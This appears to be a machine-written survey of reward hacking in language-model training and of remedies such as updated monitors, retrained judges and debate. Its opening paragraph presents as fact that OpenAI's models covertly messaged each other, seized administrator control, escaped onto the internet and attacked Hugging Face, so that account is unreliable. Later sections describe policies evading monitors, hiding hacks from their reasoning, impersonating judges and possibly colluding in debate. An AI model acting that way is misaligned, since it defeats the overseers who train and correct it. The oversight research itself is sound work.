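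Rogero reports a much worse case at OpenAI. For more than two months, the company's models exploited an internal software management system during training, at first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The company removed the models' access, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

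### Three demands on a grader

Even so, repairing a reward during training has a large advantage over trying to perfect it beforehand, because the designer can respond to what the policy actually does. In the *TestJack* audit, most gaps in the tests came to light only after someone had examined real solutions. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem on catastrophe concerns fixed rewards, accept that changing the reward typically resolves the problem, but a repair is enough only if the exploit does no irreversible harm before someone finds it.

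*The Verification Horizon* explains why the Qwen Team expects graders to need repairs indefinitely. A grader must be practical to run on millions of answers, reflect what people want, and stay reliable when a policy is being trained to score highly on it. The team argues that common graders meet at most two of these three requirements.

| Grader | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Robust under pressure |
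|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| Language-model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

The table makes judges and human reviewers look better than they are, since policies have learned to exploit both. But it shows why developers combine graders and why robustness is usually the property they have to keep restoring.

The team also cites Rice's theorem to support its claim that no fixed reward stays effective. The theorem implies that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves as intended. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a grader doesn't have to decide every case and can reject any program it can't verify. It will then also reject some good programs, and a stronger policy may write more programs that are hard to verify.

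### A monitor that changes between rounds

The monitor that the Qwen Team added to its tests examines how the policy produced each patch, and the team updates it as training goes on. The loop has six steps:

1. Record each run's commands, network requests, file access and edits, together with the final patch.
2. Compare the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. Each entry states what evidence to look for, what information could leak and how to respond.
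3. Penalise the policy when a run matches a high-risk pattern.
4. After a period of training, sample runs from the current policy, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
5. Have a reviewing agent read the sample and look for new shortcuts.
6. Add the recurring ones to the list and use the new list in the next round.

The fourth step addresses the anticipation problem from the first section. The reviewing agent reads runs by the current policy, so it can find exploits that did not appear in any run available before training.

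The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without this monitor and tested both versions on three benchmarks. A pass counts as clean if the run did not trigger the monitor.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, unmonitored | Clean passes, monitored | Flagged passes, unmonitored | Flagged passes, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| Multilingual SWE-bench | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
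| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

In the unmonitored run, the ordinary pass rate could stay high late in training while clean passes fell sharply. A developer who looked only at the test results would have missed the decline.

Clean and flagged passes together fell from 68.8 percent without the monitor to 61.1 percent with it. The monitored policy therefore looks worse on an ordinary leaderboard, although far more of its passes appear to be honest. Some of the 20-point gain in clean passes may come less from greater skill than from avoiding shortcuts, because the unmonitored policy probably used them on some tasks it could have solved honestly.

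The largest weakness is that the same monitor is used to train the policy and to identify clean passes. If 8 points of the monitored policy's 60.5 percent came from a shortcut missing from the list, the table would look the same, but the honest pass rate would be 52.5 percent. The monitor could also flag legitimate research, which would make the unmonitored policy look worse than it was.

The comparison also doesn't show how much the updates contributed, because it was between a monitor that changes and no monitor at all. A third run, with the original list of patterns left unchanged, would have tested the paper's central claim that a fixed monitor becomes inadequate as the policy improves.

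### How much a monitor has to catch

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses training that rewards a policy for completing a task and penalises it when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking the rules still earns more on average than following them, training favours breaking them.

A simple version shows what this requires of a monitor. Suppose an exploit always passes the tests, an honest attempt passes with probability *h*, and a pass earns 1. The monitor detects the exploit with probability *d*, in which case the policy earns −*c* instead of 1. The exploit then earns 1 − d(1 + c) on average, so the monitor makes honest work at least as rewarding only if:

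d ≥ (1 − h) / (1 + c)

| Chance that honest work passes | Detection needed if the exploit just loses its reward (c = 0) | Detection needed with an added penalty of 1 (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% |

A monitor that is good enough on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. A larger penalty helps, but it also punishes honest work more heavily when the monitor flags it by mistake.

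The detection rate can also fall during training. Suppose 98 percent of a policy's exploits take a form that the monitor catches 95 percent of the time, and 2 percent take a form that it catches 20 percent of the time. The monitor at first catches 93.5 percent of exploits, which is enough even on the hardest tasks in the table. But when c is 0, the common form earns only 0.05 on average, while the rare form earns 0.80. Training would suppress the common form and spread the rare one, until the monitor caught only about 20 percent of exploits. Baum calls the effort to keep improving monitors a "cat-and-mouse game" that developers might have to win every time.

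### Several interventions against one flaw

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on LeetCode problems and compared several ways of stopping it from overwriting the test function, the `run_tests()` loophole described in the first section. The original model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09 percent of answers. Without any defence, exploitation became common within 80 to 100 training steps, and the finished policies hacked 79 percent of the time.

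The researchers tried two ways of handling answers that a monitor flagged. *Penalising* took away the points a flagged answer had received for being correct. *Screening* removed the answer from the update, so the policy learned nothing from it. They paired each method with monitors of different quality and ran each combination three times.

With a perfect monitor, penalising held the hacking rate at about zero and screening held it at 0.9 percent. Both produced policies that programmed slightly better than those trained without the loophole. Screening may work less well because it never discourages related behaviour. In these runs, the policy increasingly wrote its own test function alongside correct code, and the monitor did not count this as hacking.

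Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. Penalising answers flagged by a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, kept hacking at zero, even though the probe was only about 80 percent accurate during training. The researchers also simulated a 90 percent accurate monitor by reversing one in ten of the perfect monitor's verdicts. With penalties, one of its three runs broke down, and the average hacking rate was 15 percent. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well a monitor prevented hacking, perhaps because the probe also responded to early signs of hacking.

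The rewards in the failed run match the formula above. A correctly formatted wrong answer earned 0.5, and an undetected hack earned 3.5. A detected hack lost 3 points, leaving 0.5. With 90 percent detection, the average hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than a correctly formatted wrong answer. A penalty of 3.4 would have reduced the average to 0.44, less than the wrong answer earned.

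A language-model judge caught about 85 to 95 percent of hacks but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy during training was only about 50 percent. Penalising the answers it flagged still gave some protection, but the policy learned less programming. With screening, which removes flagged answers from training, two of the three runs ended in hacking. When a monitor removes most answers, the hacks it misses make up a larger share of the remaining answers and so have more influence on the update. Inoculation prompts gave only partial protection, and results varied widely between runs.

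These runs are the most direct comparison of repairs described here, but they involve a small model and a single flaw that the researchers already understood. They show that an imperfect monitor can be good enough against a known exploit, but they don't test how quickly anyone would recognise a new one.

### Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers

Developers can repair a reward model by collecting fresh comparisons. After a round of training, people compare pairs of the new policy's answers, the developers retrain the reward model on the results, and the policy trains against the new version. The reward model's training data then covers the kinds of answers the policy now gives.

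Wolf and colleagues followed this process for four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each round, it compared answers to 1,000 instructions and also provided the gold labels.

Retraining made the judge much harder to exploit. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 200). By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. But most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version of the method the researchers tested.

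Training the judge on all the comparisons, old and new, worked better than training it only on the newest ones, probably because it had more data. The old comparisons may also help it keep detecting exploits that an earlier policy used. However, retraining takes more compute with every round. Averaging the successive judges did not work as well as keeping the data, at least with the smaller reward models.

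The choice of starting policy may matter even more for a designer who wants continuous progress. The most reliable method restarted from the original policy in every round. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores of zero or below in the third and fourth. A better judge did not undo what the policy had learned from a worse one. Because the best results came from discarding the policy's progress each round, they provide little evidence about whether a judge can keep up with a policy that retains its gains.

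The same approach could work for rubrics. In the earlier question about nursemaid's elbow, a long answer containing a false claim scored 0.9, while a short, accurate one scored 0.6. If a reviewer noticed false claims becoming more common between rounds, the designer could raise the weight on avoiding them from 1 to 5. The short answer would then earn 10 of 14 points, or 0.71, and the long one 9 of 14, or 0.64. But scores from before and after the change would not be comparable, so the designer would need a separate, unchanging measure to tell whether the policy was improving.

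### Correcting a reward from feedback

New human comparisons can also correct a handwritten reward without replacing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to the original formula. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, people compare its behaviour with that of a *reference policy* (such as one that imitates human drivers), and the correction is updated to fit their preferences.

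In the traffic simulation, the policy learned to block a slip road because this raised the average speed. Suppose blocking the road earns 24 and ordinary driving earns 20, but people prefer ordinary driving. Either adding 5 to the reward for ordinary driving or subtracting 5 from the reward for blocking would put the two in the right order. The method favours subtracting, because raising the reward for the reference policy's behaviour would also reward its mistakes. It is also designed to leave the formula unchanged wherever the formula already matches people's choices.

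The paper proves that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it performs at least as well as the reference policy on the true objective. In outline, the final policy is the best one under the corrected reward, so its behaviour never scores below the reference policy's. If the corrected reward also agrees with every comparison that people made, then people cannot have preferred the reference policy's behaviour.

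This guarantee is narrow. It requires error-free comparisons of every pair of behaviours the two policies might produce, which is impossible for a language model. It also rules out exploitation only relative to the reference policy, so a mediocre reference gives a weak guarantee. Finally, it applies only once the policy has settled. If the policy changes again as it gains abilities, the guarantee lapses until the policy settles again.

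The method matched or beat every rival and always did better than the reference policy in tests that used Pan and colleagues' simulations and simulated human choices. Training for longer on the finished reward caused no harm in the traffic and epidemic simulations, but performance eventually got worse in the insulin simulation, so even a successfully repaired reward could fail under more optimisation pressure.

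### Penalties can hide the cheating

A penalty for cheating also rewards any change that makes cheating harder to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the company accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. Mentions of hacking fell by 61 percent, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty is the likely cause.

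A developer can avoid this by using written reasoning to find exploits but never to set the reward. Rogero recommends caution because models can learn to disguise their reasoning when a monitor's verdict on it becomes part of the training signal. However, leaving reasoning out of the reward may not be enough. Baum argues that training can favour reasoning that excuses a violation even if nobody grades the reasoning. When an exploit is rewarded, training also reinforces any excuses that led up to it, because every token of an answer shares the same advantage.

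Penalising actions carries a similar risk. In the `run_tests()` experiment, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during the runs that ended in hacking, but changed little or improved in the others. In one run, the policy's answers grew unusually long, and the language-model judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. These results are consistent with the policy learning to evade the monitor, but too few runs ended in hacking to show that it was.

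Qwen's monitor is probably harder to evade than one that reads explanations, because it examines commands and network requests. A policy can more easily stop mentioning that it downloaded a fix than download one without a network request. Removing the history and closing the network is safer still, because attempts to retrieve the fix then earn no reward, whether or not the policy conceals them, so training does not favour concealing them.

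### How to tell whether repairs are keeping pace

A low rate of detected cheating could mean that repairs are working or that the policy has switched to exploits nobody has noticed. Three further measurements would help distinguish these cases.

One measure of whether repairs are keeping pace is the number of new flaws that reviewers find in each round. A falling number is encouraging only if the search stays equally thorough. If an exploit appears in 1 percent of runs, a reviewer who reads 100 runs has a 63 percent chance of seeing it, and one who reads 300 has a 95 percent chance. If it appears in 0.1 percent of runs, a reviewer who reads 300 has only a 26 percent chance.

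Two separate teams could also estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams know of 25, so about 5 are still undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to count wild animals. The estimate is too low when both teams tend to find the same kinds of flaw, which is likely if both use the same language model as a reviewer.

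Developers could also measure the time between an exploit's first use and its repair. In OpenAI's case, the first delay was more than two months, while the models found a replacement within days. For training, the number of rewarded uses may be a better measure than days. The quickest pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs took hold after 234 rewarded uses. At 256 answers per step, an exploit that appears in 1 percent of answers and always succeeds would reach that number in about 90 steps, or sooner as it spreads. If developers updated the monitor every 200 steps, the update would probably come too late.

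The most informative measurement comes from hidden checks that play no part in the repairs, which could be extra tests, a different monitor or careful human review of a random sample of runs. If clean passes keep rising according to the training monitor but stop rising according to the hidden checks, the policy has probably found something that the monitor misses. Developers will be tempted to base the next repair on what the hidden checks reveal, but once they do, those checks begin to shape the policy too, and the developers need new ones for the next round.

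## Can the policy's own ability be used to help the judge?

The repairs in the last section depend on someone noticing each new exploit, which becomes harder as the policy improves. Researchers have therefore tried to build the policy's own ability into the grader. If the model helping the judge improves along with the policy, the designer may not have to rebuild the grader each time the policy becomes more capable.

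### Using one agent to judge the next

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*. People first train an agent on tasks they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. People could not read a whole novel every time they gave the agent a reward, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is narrower than writing the book, and people can train assistants for them in the same way.

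The scheme assumes that judging work is easier than producing it. It also needs a complete list of things to check. If no assistant checks some aspect of the novel, the policy can do anything with that aspect, much as the medical policy did with whatever its rubric left out.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from one agent to the next. If each round of training corrupted 2 percent of the verdicts that were still sound, and nothing corrected them, about 18 percent would be wrong after ten rounds. Leike and colleagues suggest training agents to look for earlier agents' mistakes, but didn't test this.

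### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made the helper compete with the policy in a zero-sum game. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows one line of argument instead of reviewing every fact about both places, and relies on each agent to raise the strongest objection it can find.

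A counting problem shows how little the judge may need to check. Suppose an agent states how many of the first 1,048,576 whole numbers are prime. It must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. After 20 rounds of halving, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

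Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters with unlimited computing power could settle a very large class of problems through debate, including many that the judge could neither solve nor check alone. With real models, the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Google DeepMind used debate in a full training run in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The researchers had the right answers but used them only as gold labels, except in one comparison run.

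In each two-turn debate, a *solver* writes a solution and a *critic* writes a short critique of it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

One model plays both solver and critic under different prompts, and each role gets roughly half of every training batch. When the model gets better at mathematics, the critic gets better at finding mistakes. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the debate.

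For the reward to teach mathematics, right solutions have to earn more than wrong ones. These invented votes show how a critic can help, and how it can fail to:

| Critic | Votes for a right solution | Votes for a wrong solution | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| Finds the real error | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.50 |
| Turns the judge against every solution | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 |

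In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that the protocol can still be working correctly when the critic lies, because only the solver's first answer matters. The critic's attacks need only do more damage to wrong solutions than to right ones.

### What happened during training

In the baseline, the same judge graded solutions without a critic. The reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The solver learned to add text impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90 percent of answers contained such text by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

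Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 65 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, but the coefficient falls to 0.20.

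In the baseline, this coefficient fell steadily. With debate, it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

The last row is the comparison run, in which the reward came from the right answers. It serves as a rough ceiling. Debate gained 2.1 percentage points over the baseline, out of a possible 4.7, which is the reported "45 percent of the gap".

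The 2.1-point gain is modest. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a designer without gold labels can't tell when to stop.

The comparison has a weakness, though. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A solver that learns more slowly should also take longer to discover exploits, with or without a critic. However, accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training, and when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training, neither role improved consistently after that. The solver therefore seems to have settled rather than run out of time to start hacking. A baseline trained at the lower rate would help show whether the critic or the slower learning prevented the hacking.

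Another result may explain why the baseline's exploits spread so widely. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems, training on verified answers carried over much less well to new problems, while training to convince the judge was less affected. They suggest that a trick for fooling the judge works on nearly every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### A weaker judge and a third turn

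The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline solver exploited this judge faster. Debate with one critique did better, and debate with a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, did best, with accuracy nearly matching that of debate under the normal judge.

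In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help, probably because one critique already kept the judge's verdicts reliable. A designer could therefore use extra turns to make up for a weak judge, though this would take more computation.

In these debates, the critic mostly bluffed when the judge was weakened. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold and capital letters. The solver's rebuttals were in the same style. Accuracy improved anyway, perhaps because a right solution was still easier to defend than a wrong one.

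Instructions to behave well or badly had little lasting effect. When the solver was told to give wrong answers, training overrode the prompt and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. Another prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did so, because it got no reward for conceding.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate replaces a single incentive to fool the judge with two opposing ones, but one side can come to dominate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to going second, which lets it adapt its attack to what the solver has already written.

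The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debaters will by default learn to exploit the judge. The limit prevents padding, but it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error at length, so a weak judge could miss the mistakes it most needs help with. A stronger critic might also find a way to mislead the judge in 100 words.

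Several simpler ideas did worse than the baseline. One was to show the judge two solutions and reward the one it preferred, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. The policy learned to exploit these comparisons faster than single verdicts, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Another was to make the solver write short numbered steps, but this lowered its peak accuracy, and the judge's reliability eventually fell faster.

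A further experiment used gold labels to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned reasonably well when it only had to state whether a solution was right. Recognising the right verdict was evidently easier than convincing this judge of it, which limits how much a better critic can contribute.

### Does the critic need to be trained?

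Kenton and colleagues compare their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy still rose.

These two findings are compatible. Training compares answers within a group, so right solutions can still earn slightly higher rewards than wrong ones when a critic lowers every reward. This fails if the judge can no longer distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, as in the last row of the invented votes. Kenton and colleagues point to differences in difficulty. The other team's policy could solve almost all of its problems before training, so the team had to restrict the policy's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

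Arcadia Alignment, a research group, disagrees with DeepMind about where the benefit comes from. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) used best-of-n sampling instead of training for both the solutions and the critiques. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques didn't measurably improve the results further. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline.

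The amount of optimisation pressure could explain the difference. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions may not be enough to defeat a fixed critic, whereas thousands of training steps could teach a solver which errors that critic misses. Selection also can't carry a trick from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions and says that its results don't settle whether optimising the critic helps. It also found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on two kinds of task but lowered it on formal proofs.

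*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic's opinion improves a judge's verdict, without training any models. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution. For comparison, the judge also graded solutions that only the solver had defended. The table shows the change in the judge's score and how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

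| Critic and judge | Change in judge's score | Checked for itself, no critic | Checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In the third of these pairings, the reduction shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it.

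A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and found gains in five of eight pairings. But the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges are probably accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. This is tolerable while the critic's goal is accuracy, but it makes the judge easy to exploit when training rewards the critic for winning.

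A commenter on the update objected that a critic with no stake in winning is part of a more elaborate grader, and that the adversarial case is the one that matters. The objection is fair, but the study still suggests two easy checks before training, which are whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what it reads. Rebuttals made no difference in this study, so a single critique may be enough if the aim is only to label answers.

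Weak judges might do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two advisers resolve their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3 percent on average but lowered those of two stronger groups of judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. However, rewarding models for reaching agreement could teach them to agree on whatever the judge will accept.

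### Tasks whose answers nobody can check

DeepMind chose mathematics because the answers are known, but a developer who had known answers would train on them directly. Debate is meant for work such as long summaries, open-ended research and questions of judgement. Kenton and colleagues warn that in such work a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. A critic can point to the line where a proof's arithmetic fails, but often has nothing comparable to point to in an essay.

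Mathematics may also have been unusually hard in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a flawed argument can still reach the right number. If a task rewarded sound reasoning instead, the judge could reject a solution after finding one clear flaw.

Another theoretical obstacle is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many plausible parts. The debater knows that one part must be false, but the opponent has no practical way to find it. To counter this, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a debater should lose if its case depends too sensitively on any small part.

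Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says that 66 do, but the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a 26 percent chance of exposing the lie. If the debater instead says that 50 do, a single false report could reverse the result, and the same check may have only a 2 percent chance of finding it, so the rule forbids this kind of argument.

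The debate then continues on the part the opponent picks, until it reaches something a person can judge. An opponent with a 1 in 4 chance of following the lie at each of five levels will reach the bottom with it about once in 1,024 attempts. That is a lot of attempts, but searching every branch would mean checking about 9.5 billion parts. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement purely as a source of yes-or-no answers.

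The guarantee covers only claims that survive a few small errors. A chain of 50 steps that must all be right is as sensitive to error as the case with 50 papers, and much careful reasoning has that form. Training may also fail to reach the strategies that the theory recommends. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models with a related protocol, and the models exploited weaknesses in it or stopped producing informative arguments. The experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, so the failure is weak evidence about larger ones.

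Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing DeepMind's method on such tasks by replacing gold labels with a much stronger judge that isn't used in training. This judge would also have flaws, but it could show whether debate still slows the decline.

### People judging far stronger systems

The judge and policy in DeepMind's main experiment were close in ability. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the new problems, and the policy trained by debate peaked at 74.7 percent. The two models also had similar designs and training data, so the judge could probably follow most of what it read. A person assessing a far more capable system might not be able to, and Kenton and colleagues accept that this larger gap could cause different kinds of failure.

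In practice, however, they expect each generation of models to judge the next. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of grading answers. This keeps the gap in ability between each judge and the model it judges small, but a judge that learned from flawed verdicts could pass its errors on, a question that recursive reward modelling also left open.

The protection appears to weaken as the gap in ability between policy and judge widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given difference in ability, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. In the weakened-judge runs, a rebuttal made up for much of the lost accuracy, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable from the start and still got worse.

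Debate also depends on both sides arguing to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that models that were already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Because the critic and the solver are the same model, the critic might deliberately not report a serious fault it had found. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training early, while the model has no inclination to collude, and relying on the competing rewards to keep collusion from developing. The mathematics experiment couldn't test this, because its models had nothing to gain by colluding.
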